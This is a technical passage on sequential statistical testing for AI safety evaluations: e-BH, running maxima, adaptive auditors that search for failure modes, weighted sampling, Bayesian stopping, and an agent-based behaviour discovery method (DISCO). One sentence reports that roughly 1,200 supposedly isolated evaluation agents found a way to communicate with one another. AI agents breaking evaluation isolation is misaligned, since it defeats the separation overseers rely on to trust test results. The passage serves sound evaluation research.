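Their counterexample has two streams of fair coin tosses, and the second stream always shows the first stream's next toss. A gambler bets on heads in the first stream, and each round multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 on heads or 0.5 on tails. The game is fair, so the money is a local e-process. After the first toss, the gambler looks at the second stream and plays another round only if the next toss will be heads.

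| First toss | Second toss | Gambler stops after | Money at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Two tosses | $2.25 |
| Heads | Tails | One toss | $1.50 |
| Tails | Heads | Two tosses | $0.75 |
| Tails | Tails | One toss | $0.50 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, and their average is $1.25 instead of $1. A gambler who kept playing until the second stream showed tails would average $2. Each stream on its own looks like a series of fair tosses, so no check on a single stream would reveal the problem.

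A test of the first stream alone is still valid at any stopping time, because Ville's inequality limits the chance that the first gambler's money ever reaches $20 to 5%. But e-BH relies on the gambler's average money, which is too high. Wang and Ramdas show that excess in the averages raises the FDR bound in proportion. Here the averages are $1.25 for the first stream and $1 for the second, so the bound rises from α to 1.125α. Wang and colleagues note that one divided by a stopped local e-process is still a valid p-value. Applying e-BH to local e-processes therefore can't be worse than applying the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to dependent p-values, which caps the FDR at 3.6α for twenty metrics.

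### A condition that makes local bets safe

Wang and colleagues give a condition under which bets designed for single streams are valid on the record of all streams. In round n, the developer has an input Xₙ and observes a set of results Yₙ, one for each metric. Given the input, the result on each metric follows a distribution that stays the same from round to round. Their Assumption 3.1 is that, for every n from 2 onwards,

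Yₙ is independent of (X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁, Y₁, …, Yₙ₋₁) given Xₙ.

Earlier inputs and results can thus affect the current results only through the current input. The results within one round can depend on each other in any way.

Theorem 3.3 concerns e-processes that multiply one bet per round. If each bet's expected multiplier is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whatever the input, then the product is a global e-process under Assumption 3.1. (If the null hypothesis allows several values of an unknown parameter, the developer computes the product for each value and keeps the smallest.) The proof relies on the fact that, given the next input, the distribution of the next results doesn't depend on anything observed earlier, so the next bet is still fair or unfavourable. No stopping rule based on the record can therefore make the product's expected value exceed 1. Wang and colleagues list the SPRT's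 likelihood ratios among their examples, so the theorem covers the bets in the running example.

The theorem holds however the inputs arise. A developer can choose the next prompt after studying every earlier result, because the bet is fair whichever prompt the developer picks. The developer can also look at the next prompt before deciding whether to stop. Bet sizes can depend on results from other streams, so the developer can bet more on the fraud stream after seeing failures in the stream for cooperation with misuse.

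This freedom requires a stricter null hypothesis. An acceptable metric must have a failure rate of at most 1% on every prompt the developer might choose, not just on average, so that the bets are fair whatever the prompt. Suppose the model always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never fails on the others. Its average failure rate is 1%, but a developer who reads each prompt in advance could accept the bets sure to win and stop before one sure to lose.

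If the developer draws each prompt at random from a fixed distribution and decides whether to stop before seeing the next one, a limit on the average rate is enough, because the draw then counts as part of the result rather than as an input.

### Prompts, memory, graders and model updates

Wang and colleagues take their main example from genomics, but the condition also applies directly to AI evaluation. Given the prompt, a model's response and its scores must not depend on earlier results. A model with fixed weights meets this condition if every test starts from a fresh context, the sampling is independent, and the same grader scores every transcript by the same standard. The scores on a single transcript can still be strongly related. For example, a judge may mark a conversation down on both fraud and cooperation with misuse because of the same sentence, and the guarantee still holds.

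Shared memory breaks the condition. An agent that saves notes during one task and reads them during later ones may fail on task 50 because of something it wrote on task 12. The developer can restore the condition by treating the saved notes as part of the input, if the notes capture everything that carries over. But the null hypothesis then has to be that the failure rate stays at or below 1% whatever the notes contain. Separate sessions don't guarantee isolation either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated evaluation agents found a way to communicate with one another.

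A grader can also carry information from one test to the next. If a human reviewer becomes stricter after seeing a serious failure, later scores depend on earlier ones even though the model's responses do not. The same is true if an automated judge ranks each transcript against previous ones. Replacing the judge halfway through the test changes the distribution of the scores, and a stricter replacement could raise the recorded failure rate of an acceptable metric above 1%.

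Late scores can reproduce the coin-toss example almost exactly. Suppose an automated grader scores transcripts for fraud within seconds, human reviewers score them for misaligned behaviour a day later, and the two scores tend to agree. A developer can then use today's fraud scores to predict tomorrow's scores for misaligned behaviour, and stop just before a run of passes. Wang and colleagues warn about asynchronous experiments for this reason. A simple remedy is to add a transcript to the totals only when all its scores have arrived, and to ignore partial scores when deciding whether to stop.

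If a developer updates the model in the middle of a test, a large balance is still valid evidence that some version exceeded its limit, but it doesn't show that the current version does. The evidence is valid because every bet remains fair if every version is within its limit whatever happened earlier. A developer who fixes a fraud problem after 200 prompts and keeps the old balance might declare the repaired model failing because of evidence from the old one. Starting again from $1 after each update avoids this but discards the earlier data.

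Bets on a fixed prompt list can also become unfair if the developer draws prompts without replacement. Suppose exactly one of the list's 100 prompts makes the model fail, and the null hypothesis is about the failure rate on this list. If the developer goes through the list in random order without repeats, each prompt the model passes makes a failure on the next one more likely. A bettor who stops at the first failure ends with $1.29 on average. Drawing prompts with replacement keeps the bet fair.

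### Declarations that later data withdraw

E-BH uses the current balances, so a declaration can disappear as more data arrives. In the earlier example, four metrics had $107 each after 100 prompts. If all four pass the next four prompts, each balance falls to just under $99 and e-BH no longer declares any of them failing. The FDR bound holds after both the 100th and 104th prompts, but the developer has lost four declarations by collecting more data.

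Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, argue that a researcher should never have to regret collecting data. To illustrate a case they describe with two hypotheses, suppose that α = 0.05 and the balances are first $25 and $10, then $15 and $30 after more data. e-BH requires $40 to declare one hypothesis or $20 each to declare both, so it declares neither at either time. If the researcher had stopped collecting data on the first hypothesis at $25 and continued with the second, e-BH would have declared both.

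To remove such regrets and make declarations permanent, a procedure would have to use each metric's running maximum, the highest balance it has reached so far. For independent streams the FDR bound still holds, because one divided by the running maximum is a valid p-value and the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg theorem applies. But the running maximum is not an e-process, since a gambler in a fair game who could always claim the highest past balance would come out ahead. The bound can therefore fail when streams are dependent.

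Tavyrikov and colleagues prove this with an example of two acceptable metrics. With α = 0.05, both metrics' balances start at $10 with probability 10% and at zero otherwise. In each round, one of three equally likely things happens: both balances halve, the first doubles while the second halves, or the second doubles while the first halves. Each balance averages $1 at all times. The two can never both be at $20 at once, because their product never exceeds 100. But one can reach $20 and fall before the other reaches $20. If e-BH uses running maxima, it then declares both metrics failing. In a million simulated runs, the FDR was about 1.08α, or 5.4% at α = 0.05. The ratio is the same for any α up to one half, because changing α only rescales the balances. Tavyrikov and colleagues also show that averaging the running maxima fails to control the familywise error rate in the same example.

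A developer can make declarations permanent without running maxima by no longer counting results on a metric once e-BH declares it failing. This freezes the metric's balance, which stays above the threshold because further declarations only lower the threshold. The moment of freezing is a stopping time based on the record of all streams, so if the e-process is global, the frozen balance is still an e-value and the FDR bound holds. Freezing doesn't recover peaks that pass before e-BH has declared anything, like the $25 in the example with two hypotheses.

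Sequential BH works the same way, since it stops testing a metric once it declares that metric failing. If the totals are log-likelihood ratios that meet Assumption 3.1, and the boundaries are log(K/(sα)) and log(sβ/K), the e-BH proof applies to the declarations and, with the reversed bets, to the clearances. Both original bounds, (K₀/K)α for the FDR and (K₁/K)β for the FNR, then hold under any dependence between metrics within a round. The developer needs the factor of 3.6 only when they know nothing about a test beyond how likely it is to cross each boundary.

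For developers who want running maxima, Tavyrikov and colleagues apply an adjuster, a function that shrinks the maximum enough to make it an e-process again. An adjuster A is a nondecreasing function for which the integral of A(x)/x² from 1 to infinity is at most 1. Simple examples are √x − 1 and 0.1x^0.9. Applying e-BH to the adjusted maxima keeps the FDR at or below (K₀/K)α. Wang and colleagues recommend adjusters for a different problem, because an adjusted local e-process is also valid at stopping times based on the record of all streams.

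Adjusters are expensive. For twenty metrics and α = 0.05, the highest balance must reach the following levels.

| Rule | One failure | Five together | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-BH on current balances | $400 | $80 | $20 |
| Running maxima, α divided by 3.6 | $1,439 | $288 | $72 |
| Running maxima, adjuster 0.1x^0.9 | $10,053 | $1,681 | $360 |
| Running maxima, adjuster √x − 1 | $160,801 | $6,561 | $441 |

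For a lone metric with a true failure rate of 3%, the adjuster √x − 1 adds about 450 prompts on average and the adjuster 0.1x^0.9 adds about 240. The harmonic correction, which divides α by 3.6, adds only 97. It is valid because Ville's inequality turns the running maximum into a p-value, and the correction allows p-values to depend on each other in any way. Like adjusters, it works with local e-processes. If the developer expects only one or two failures, sequential Holm on running maxima has even lower thresholds, $400 for the first declaration and $380 for the second. Ville's inequality protects it from both problems.

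Tavyrikov and colleagues also ran a simulation with 200 hypotheses and 2,000 observations on each, repeated 10,000 times. The data were normally distributed, with a mean of 0 under the null hypothesis and 0.1 under the alternative. A fixed, randomly generated matrix set the correlations between hypotheses, and the observations were independent over time. E-BH on unadjusted running maxima kept the FDR below α throughout, even though no theorem guarantees this. Adjusting the maxima appreciably reduced power, the share of false null hypotheses that the procedure rejects, because it raises the evidence required for rejection. At α = 0.05, rejecting just one of the 200 hypotheses requires a log-likelihood ratio of 8.3 without adjustment and 16.6 with √x − 1, while the ratio for a false null hypothesis averages 10 by the end of the simulation.

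### More declarations from the same evidence

E-BH often has an FDR far below its limit, so it misses failures it could have declared. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (Lee and Ren, 2024) describes this as a major obstacle to using e-BH. Part of the loss comes from overshoot, because a metric that needs an e-value of 80 gains nothing from reaching 200. Wang and Ramdas multiply e-values by a boosting factor, often between 1.3 and 10 in simple settings, but this requires knowing the e-values' distribution under the null hypothesis. For a monitored metric, that distribution depends on the stopping rule, and a developer who stops after looking at all the streams can rarely calculate it.

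Closed e-BH doesn't require this knowledge. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025) prove in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* that it always allows at least the declarations e-BH makes and sometimes more. A proposed set of R declarations is allowed if, for every possible group S of metrics, the average e-value in S is at least 1/α times the share of the R declarations that would be false if S contained exactly the acceptable metrics. One of these groups is the true set of acceptable metrics, and its average e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most α. If the e-processes are global, this argument also works at any stopping time. It doesn't work for running maxima, where Tavyrikov and colleagues' counterexample applies again.

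The gain can be large when many metrics have moderate evidence. Suppose the twenty balances are $39, $37, $35 and so on down to $1. E-BH declares nothing, because even the balance closest to its threshold, the tenth, is $21 and would have to be $40. Closed e-BH declares all twenty, including the metric with $1, which has no evidence of failure. It can include that metric because one false declaration among twenty is exactly 5%, which satisfies the FDR limit. But a developer should not report that metric as a finding in its own right.

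The gain is small when only one metric is failing. Closed e-BH can declare that metric on its own if its balance and the other nineteen balances, each counted up to $20, total at least $400. If each of the others has $1, the threshold falls from $400 to $381. The balances of acceptable metrics usually shrink below $1 as testing continues, so the reduction will often be smaller.

*Improved E-Value Thresholds with Applications to Multiple and Sequential Testing* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lowers the thresholds by assuming that an e-value's distribution under the null hypothesis is smooth. Markov's inequality is exact only when the probability is concentrated in spikes at zero and at the threshold. Such spikes are impossible if the distribution has a density whose slope never exceeds a known limit L. With L = 1 and α = 0.05, the method multiplies every e-BH threshold by 0.56, however the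 metrics depend on one another, so a lone metric would need $225 instead of $400. The result doesn't apply to pass/fail tests, because their balances take only separate values (one for each combination of passes and failures) and so have no density.

Weights are a simpler option when some failures matter more than others. Before testing, the developer assigns each metric a weight, averaging 1 across the metrics, and multiplies its balance by that weight. The FDR bound stays the same. If biological weapons uplift has a weight of 4 and the other nineteen metrics share the remaining 16 equally, uplift needs $100 for a lone declaration, while each of the others needs $475.

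Randomisation can increase power without any extra assumptions. An earlier method by Xu and Ramdas, called U-eBH, divides all the e-values by one random number between 0 and 1 and then applies e-BH. Bose and Bartroff (2026), in *Optimal Certified Multiple Testing with E-values*, found a better rule. It draws a single uniform random number U and declares metric i failing if

U ≤ (α/K) × Σⱼ min(xᵢ, xⱼ),

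where the x's are the e-values and the sum covers all K metrics, including i itself. A metric with $200, when all the others have nothing, then has a 50% chance of being declared failing. The rule always includes the metrics that e-BH would declare, and its FDR is at most (K₀/K)α under any dependence. Within a class of rules that limits the average evidence each declaration can claim to the metric's actual e-value, no other rule gives any metric a higher chance of declaration. Closed e-BH lies outside this class.

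Bose and Bartroff simulated 100 hypotheses, 30 of them with real effects. With independent data and moderately strong effects, their rule found 29.4% of the real effects, compared with 26.0% for U-eBH and 14.6% for e-BH. The largest gain over e-BH in any setting was 16.4 percentage points, and the gains shrank when effects were very weak or very strong. They computed the e-values from fixed data, without monitoring.

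A developer must draw the random number U only after testing has ended. If a developer testing one metric draws U at the start and stops as soon as the balance reaches U × $20, the chance of a false alarm can be as high as 20% instead of 5%, because the developer can wait for the balance to reach a target often far below $20. Drawing again after each prompt would be worse, since the developer could continue until a lucky draw produced a declaration. Even a single draw at the end may be hard to defend in a release decision, because two developers with identical results could reach opposite conclusions.

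## An auditor who chooses the next prompt from earlier results

Wang and colleagues' theorem lets a developer choose each prompt after studying all the earlier results, but it requires an acceptable metric to stay within its limit on every prompt the developer might pick. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues proposed a framework that requires only good performance on every sufficiently common group of prompts. It suits the many practitioners who test AI systems by assembling 10 to 50 cases, using each result to choose the next one, and stopping without a fixed rule.

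### What a search for hard cases does to the average

Suppose requests for fake invoices make up 5% of the prompts for a fraud metric. The model helps with 60% of them and never helps with any other kind of fraud, so its failure rate is 3%. An auditor tries ten prompts about other kinds of fraud, which all pass, and then one about a fake invoice, which fails. The auditor tries six more invoice prompts, and four of those fail. That makes 5 failures in 17 prompts, or 29%, almost ten times the true rate. The figure would move towards 60% if the auditor kept testing invoice prompts, whereas an auditor who never thought of invoices would report 0%.

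An auditor following hunches doesn't know how likely each prompt was to be picked, so can't weight the results to undo the distortion. The failures are still good evidence about fake invoices, as long as the auditor chose that topic before seeing each result. The audit can therefore test whether the model has a weak spot, even though it can't estimate the average.

### Two null hypotheses

Zhou and colleagues score successes instead of failures, so a high score is good. Write V(S) for the average score on a subgroup S of prompts and q for the lowest acceptable score. A failure mode is a subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of all prompts and has V(S) < q. The framework tests two hypotheses:

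- **The model's null:** V(S) ≥ q for every subgroup with a share of at least ε.
- **The auditor's null:** by round m at the latest, the auditor's search reaches a point after which every subgroup it picks has V(S) < q.

Rejecting the model's null means declaring a failure, and rejecting the auditor's null means the model has passed this audit. The number m is the auditor's budget for finding a failure mode.

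A subgroup can be any collection of prompts, even if they share no recognisable topic, so the model's null is stricter than it sounds. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Those prompts, together with four times as many on which the model succeeds, form a subgroup with a 5% share and a success rate of 80%. With ε = 0.05 and q = 0.85, this subgroup counts as a failure mode, although the model succeeds on 99% of prompts overall.

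### A short audit by hand

In each round, the auditor names a subgroup, draws a prompt from it at random and scores the reply. The simplest e-process is a likelihood ratio like the one in the SPRT:

Eₜ = the product, over rounds k = 1 to t, of p(Yₖ; q − δ) / p(Yₖ; q),

where Yₖ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and p(Y; γ) is the probability of that result at a success rate of γ. The auditor chooses δ beforehand. With q = 0.90 and δ = 0.30, each failure multiplies the auditor's money by 4 and each pass multiplies it by 2/3. If every subgroup the auditor may pick has a success rate of at least 90%, no choice of subgroup makes the game favourable. At α = 0.05, the auditor can therefore reject the model's null on reaching $20.

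With this bet, the auditor's money shrinks in the long run against any subgroup with a success rate above 77%, even if the rate is between 77% and 90% and therefore still below the limit. An adaptive version, based on universal inference, replaces the fixed q − δ with an estimate from the earlier results, so the auditor can learn how large a failure rate to bet on.

The other weakness is that money lost during the search has to be won back. Zhou and colleagues handle this with a changepoint version that splits the stake over many possible starting rounds. Its value after round t is the sum of wⱼEⱼ:ₜ over starting rounds j up to t, where Eⱼ:ₜ counts only the results from round j onwards and the weights wⱼ add to 1. The table shows both versions applied to the fraud audit, with the changepoint stake split equally over the first twenty rounds.

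| Prompt | Topic | Result | Likelihood ratio | Changepoint version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Other frauds | Ten passes | $0.02 | $0.10 |
| 11 | Fake invoice | Failure | $0.07 | $0.59 |
| 12 | Fake invoice | Failure | $0.28 | $2.57 |
| 13 | Fake invoice | Pass | $0.18 | $1.75 |
| 14 | Fake invoice | Failure | $0.74 | $7.19 |
| 15 | Fake invoice | Pass | $0.49 | $4.83 |
| 16 | Fake invoice | Failure | $1.97 | $19.51 |
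| 17 | Fake invoice | Failure | $7.89 | $78.26 |

The changepoint version rejects the model's null at the 17th prompt, while the plain likelihood ratio would need another failure to reject it. But the hedge can delay rejection. If the auditor had started with fake invoices and seen the same seven results, the likelihood ratio would have passed $20 at the fourth prompt and the changepoint version only at the seventh.

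### What it takes to pass

The auditor tests the auditor's null by betting in the other direction, on a success rate of q + δ′, and counting only results from round m onwards. With m = 40 and a bet on 98%, each pass multiplies the money by 1.09 and each failure divides it by five. The money takes at least 36 passes to reach $20, so the model can pass the audit at the 75th prompt at the earliest.

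Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can often pass a model before round m. Suppose two searches pick the same subgroups through round m − 1, and only the first then settles on a failure mode. The data through round m − 1 have the same distribution in both cases, so a test that often passed the second model before round m would pass the first just as often.

The audit stops when either balance reaches 1/α. The two nulls can't both be true, because if the search has settled on failing subgroups, a failure mode exists. The chance of a false rejection across both tests is therefore at most α, without any correction for running two.

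Ideally, passing would mean that the model has no failure mode. Under Theorem 1, this requires the auditor's strategy to be asymptotically consistent, which means that whenever a failure mode exists, the scores of the subgroups it picks converge to a value below q. As m grows without limit, the auditor's null is then false exactly when the model's null is true. This follows because scores that converge below q reveal a failure mode, and consistency ensures this convergence whenever one exists. According to Zhou and colleagues, many strategies are consistent, including random sampling combined with a good enough predictor of the scores.

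### A pass from an auditor who may have missed something

Theorem 1 applies to unlimited budgets, but a real audit may have a budget of 40 prompts. A pass then establishes, with 5% error, only that at least one subgroup the auditor picked from round m onwards met the threshold. An auditor who picks the wrong subgroups to test will usually get a pass.

This is much weaker than the bound on missed failures for a fixed metric. In the running example, a metric with a 3% failure rate has at most a 10% chance of being cleared, regardless of anyone's skill. The audit limits only the chance of passing a model after the auditor has found its weakness. If auditors fail to find the weakness in 40% of flawed models, up to 43% of flawed models could pass (the 40%, plus 5% of the other 60%). A bound on the FNR across many audits would also have to count the flawed models whose weakness the auditor didn't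 find, which the auditor's null leaves out.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes multiplying the odds that a model is unsafe by (1 − a)/(1 − b) after a clean result, where a is the chance that the procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model and b is the chance that it does so from a safe one. If the odds start even and the auditor wrongly flags 5% of safe models, a clean result leaves a 30% chance that the model is unsafe when the auditor catches 60% of unsafe models, and a 5% chance when the auditor catches 95%.

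A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself make a clean result strong evidence of safety. In Kaur's example, five clean results from a procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones are weaker evidence than a single clean result from a procedure with rates of 90% and 10%. Repeating an audit also helps only if the repetitions are independent, and an auditor who tends to overlook one kind of failure will probably do so every time.

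### Experiments on science questions, clinical notes and birds

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated answers to GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions, instead of testing a language model. They assigned an accuracy to each combination of subject and education level and generated right and wrong answers at random. The accuracy threshold was 85%. Accuracy in chemistry ranged from 25% to 40% in the worst setting, from 50% to 75% in the next, from 60% to 77% in the mildest, and from 92% to 96% when there was no failure mode. They ran 100 audits per setting, each with α = 0.05, m = 40 and at most 250 questions.

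They compared four auditors:

- one sampled evenly across the known subgroups;
- one relied on a predictor trained on 30 extra answers before the audit;
- an "oracle" knew where the failures were;
- an adaptive auditor retrained a set of small neural networks after every scored question, then chose questions with low predicted accuracy or, if it had found no weak subgroup, explored uncertain areas.

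The adaptive auditor detected failures much more often than the two auditors that planned their sampling in advance. It did best when it combined the estimated failure rate with the changepoint hedge. Adding the hedge to a fixed bet made little difference. The two planned auditors often passed models that had a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues note that these results are mathematically correct, since the models did pass those audits, but that readers could mistake a pass for robustness.

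The oracle needed only 15 to 25 questions, in line with the paper's headline figure of about 20. An auditor who has to search needs more. Conclusions this quick can only be detections, because with a threshold of 85% and m = 40, even a perfect record isn't enough to pass before about the 58th question.

No method reported a failure mode when there was none, though zero false alarms in 100 audits is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. The test was easy in chemistry, where accuracy was well above the threshold. The search was also easier than many safety audits would be, because chemistry makes up 42% of the questions and a failure mode can be as small as 5% of them.

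In the appendix, the adaptive auditor departs from the theory by choosing the single question with the lowest predicted accuracy instead of drawing at random from a subgroup. This does no harm when the model's accuracy on every question is above the threshold. But if a model were very bad at 1% of questions and good enough at the rest to satisfy the null, an auditor who chose only from that 1% could wrongly reject the null.

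The experiment on clinical notes is the only one with real model errors. A language-model pipeline extracted information in 28 categories, such as housing and substance use, from 81 notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, with agreement ranging from 58% to 100% by category. The threshold was 83%, and each of the 40 audits could use up to 400 comparisons. The combined version again had the highest power and, apart from the oracle, needed the fewest observations. The auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled.

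Eleven of the 28 categories were below the threshold, so the pipeline did have failure modes and this experiment couldn't measure false alarms. A single category makes up only 3.6% of the comparisons, less than the 5% minimum, so a failure mode has to span at least two categories.

A third experiment audited an image classifier on 200 bird species. The classifier's accuracy was simulated and was lowest for 18 black species. The results were similar. Changing m to 10 or 70 in the science-question experiment also made little difference to how the methods compared.

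Red-teamers often write their own prompts instead of drawing them from real traffic. Zhou and colleagues simulated this with questions generated by a language model, and warn that the conclusions apply to the prompts the generator tends to produce. A detected weakness is real, but it may affect less than 5% of actual use. A model may pass only because the generator rarely writes prompts that cause trouble.

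### Recovering the average with known probabilities

A developer who needs the average failure rate can still favour informative prompts if a computer picks them with known probabilities. Suppose fake invoices make up 5% of the prompts but are picked half the time. Each invoice result then gets a weight of 0.1 (5% ÷ 50%), and every other result gets a weight of 1.9 (95% ÷ 50%). If the model fails on 60% of invoices, those failures add 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 3 percentage points, to the weighted average, the same as they would if prompts were picked in their normal proportions.

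*CELEUS* (2026) builds on this idea for a fixed pool of N questions. A smaller model first predicts the loss on every question (1 for a wrong answer, for example, and 0 for a right one). The program then picks questions where it expects the prediction to be furthest off, and after each pick it computes

(observed losses so far + predicted losses for the rest)/N + (actual loss − predicted loss)/(N × probability of this pick).

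The last term corrects the predictions, and dividing by the selection probability removes the effect of uneven selection. The expected value of this quantity is the true average for the pool, whatever happened earlier. The auditor can therefore bet against every candidate value for the average and keep those for which the betting balance has never reached the rejection threshold. The values kept form an interval that stays valid however often the developer looks at it. Every remaining question has at least 40% of the chance of selection it would have under uniform sampling, so no correction can become too large.

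On three benchmarks with 68,000 to 128,000 questions, *CELEUS* needed 3,156 to 5,840 scored answers to reach an interval five percentage points wide, 54% to 62% fewer than a standard e-process with uniform sampling. Much of the reduction came from a better interval for a fixed pool, since uniform sampling with that interval already needed 37% to 46% fewer answers. Leaving the weights out of the final estimate biased it by one to two percentage points.

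An earlier method, Cer-Eval, groups the questions using the same results from which it calculates its interval. In a simulation designed to expose this problem, it stopped with an interval that missed the true value 16.1% of the time, against a stated limit of 5%. The rate for *CELEUS* was 2.1%.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used earlier models' answers to predict which questions would be informative, and found that uniform sampling sometimes did better than more adaptive rules. When some questions are very unlikely to be picked, their answers could need huge corrections, so the bets used to construct the interval have to be small.

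For safety metrics, the size of the pool may be a bigger obstacle. To draw conclusions beyond the pool, *CELEUS* widens its interval by an amount that depends only on the pool's size, N. With the settings in the paper, a pool of fewer than about 3,500 questions can't give an interval as narrow as five percentage points, even if the developer scores every answer. For a pool of 160 conversations, the widening alone adds 12 points to each side. Even an interval five points wide can't distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 3%.

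### Bayesian stopping

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a software package from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. The package fits a statistical model to all the results on a task and calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability if the model is right. The default probability is 97%. In the experiments, testing stopped when the interval was narrower than five percentage points or had almost stopped shrinking.

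Pilditch tested it in nine settings, with about 200 prompts and ten repetitions of each, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stopping early saved 57% to 97% of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the final scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.006 on average and by at most 0.022.

These savings come with a weaker guarantee than an e-process provides. The rule controls the width of the interval but doesn't control how often the interval contains the true value. In one simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value about 80% of the time. Pilditch also warns that adaptive item selection, or a model that changes during the test, may compromise the stopping decisions. The method assumes that results within a task are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint distribution, and that the prompts already tested are typical of the rest.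 Given the 17 results from the fraud audit, it would centre its estimate far above the true rate of 3%.

When events are rare, a short run can record no successes and make the estimate look more precise than it is. The package therefore multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated rate is below 1%. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because the lowest rate was about 5%.

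### Twenty audits at once

Each of these methods deals with one claim at a time, so false alarms add up again if a developer runs twenty audits at the 5% level. The rule that Zhou and colleagues' two tests need no correction applies only within a single audit.

The audits produce e-processes, so the developer can apply e-BH to the twenty balances against the model's nulls. The changepoint balance of $78 in the fraud example would then be too small for a lone declaration, which requires $400. But once an auditor has found a bad weakness, raising the balance from $20 to $400 takes only four or five more fake-invoice prompts on average, compared with more than 200 prompts on a metric with a 3% failure rate in the running example.

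The bets in each audit must also stay fair given what the developer has learned from the other nineteen. This holds under the same conditions as in the stopped e-BH procedure, provided that every prompt is a fresh random draw from the chosen subgroup. Applying e-BH a second time, to the balances against the auditors' nulls, would limit the expected share of passes in which the auditor had already settled on a failure mode, but it would not cover failure modes that no auditor found.

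For average failure rates, the developer could divide a 5% error rate equally among the twenty *CELEUS* intervals by calculating each at the 99.75% level. All twenty would then be correct together at least 95% of the time. Pilditch's method has no guaranteed error rate to divide.

The developer may also want to move effort between audits as results come in. *Adaptive Learn-then-Test* does something similar when selecting settings for AI models. It uses e-processes to test candidates from a fixed list, uses earlier results to choose which to test next, and stops early. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) addresses the case where the auditor can also invent new behaviours to test during the audit, so that the list itself depends on the data.

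## An AI agent that chooses which behaviours to test: DISCO

If a red-teamer finds five conversations in which a model forged a receipt, those examples don't establish how the model usually responds to such requests. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, which David Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2026, addresses how to get from examples to patterns. An AI agent proposes patterns that a target model might show, sends the model prompts, and reports the patterns it has enough evidence for. The agent starts without a list of metrics, so nobody knows in advance how many hypotheses it will test.

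### Patterns, examples and a query budget

Madras and colleagues define a behaviour through a null hypothesis that the target model does not have it. In one example, the null hypothesis is that the model's summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words at most 20% of the time. Rejecting it is a discovery that they do so more than 20% of the time. A discovery plays the same role as a declared failure on a safety metric, although the behaviour need not be harmful.

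A behaviour discovery algorithm takes a target model, a query budget B and a family of hypotheses. It sends the model at most B queries and returns the hypotheses it rejects. In one experiment, the agent had 900 queries in rounds of 30, so it could have tested thirty hypotheses for one round each or ten for three rounds each. The best split depends on the target model. If the first round usually gives a clear answer, the agent can move on quickly, but noisy behaviours need several rounds.

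### How often existing searches are wrong

Madras and colleagues first evaluated five existing ways of using language models to search for behaviours. The simplest is to ask the target model to describe its own behaviour. Two others spread queries over a fixed set of categories. In adaptive red teaming, an agent writes small batches of difficult prompts based on earlier responses. The "investigator agent" also adapts, and keeps a log of every query and response. None of the five uses a statistical test.

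Their false discovery rates, averaged over all tasks, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95. The rates varied a lot by task and model. On a task about recipe lengths, adaptive red teaming had a false discovery rate of 0.08 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the search and 0.83 when Gemini 3.5 Flash ran it.

There is no answer key for these tasks, so the researchers estimated the rates by trying to replicate each discovery. They gave a fresh agent only the text of the hypothesis and told it to try to disprove the hypothesis as well as prove it. The agent wrote 100 new prompts, scored the responses and calculated a p-value. The researchers counted a discovery as true if this p-value was at most 0.05. For the FDR, they mainly used the statistician John Storey's estimate, which doubles the share of p-values above 0.5. The reasoning is that p-values from false discoveries are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so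 about half of them are above 0.5.

In replication, a real but small effect may miss the 0.05 cutoff, and a false discovery has up to a 5% chance of passing it. The verifying agent also uses the same models as the search and may interpret a vaguely worded hypothesis differently.

The first remedy was to add e-BH. The search method used half the budget to propose hypotheses, the other half went to testing them with new prompts, and e-BH then picked the discoveries. This brought the average FDR close to the target of 0.1, but true discoveries fell by 36% on average for the same total budget. On some tasks the FDR stayed well above the target. It was 0.29 for self-reports on a task about left- and right-handedness, which Madras and colleagues attribute to hypotheses that were hard to test as worded.

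Part of the 36% loss comes from giving up half the search budget. Another part comes from e-BH, which requires the developer to fix a maximum number of hypotheses beforehand. If the developer sets the maximum at 30 and the agent tests only 15, every threshold is twice as high as it would be with a maximum of 15.

### How DISCO works

DISCO, short for Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes, uses the actual count. To make that safe, it restricts what the agent can see. Each round goes as follows:

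1. A selector agent proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one that is still open.
2. If the hypothesis is new, another agent commits to a statistical test and a baseline rate before anyone writes a prompt. Later rounds on this hypothesis use the same test.
3. A separate agent, which has seen none of the earlier responses, writes a batch of prompts.
4. The target model responds, an automated rater labels the responses, and the test gives a p-value p.
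5. The program converts p to an e-value, κ × p^(κ−1), and multiplies the hypothesis's running product by it. The constant κ lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values are more aggressive bets.
6. The program freezes the hypothesis if its running product has reached a ceiling, e_max, or if it has had the maximum number of rounds, n_max. A frozen hypothesis gets no more prompts.

When the budget runs out, the program applies e-BH to all the running products, using the number of hypotheses the agent tested.

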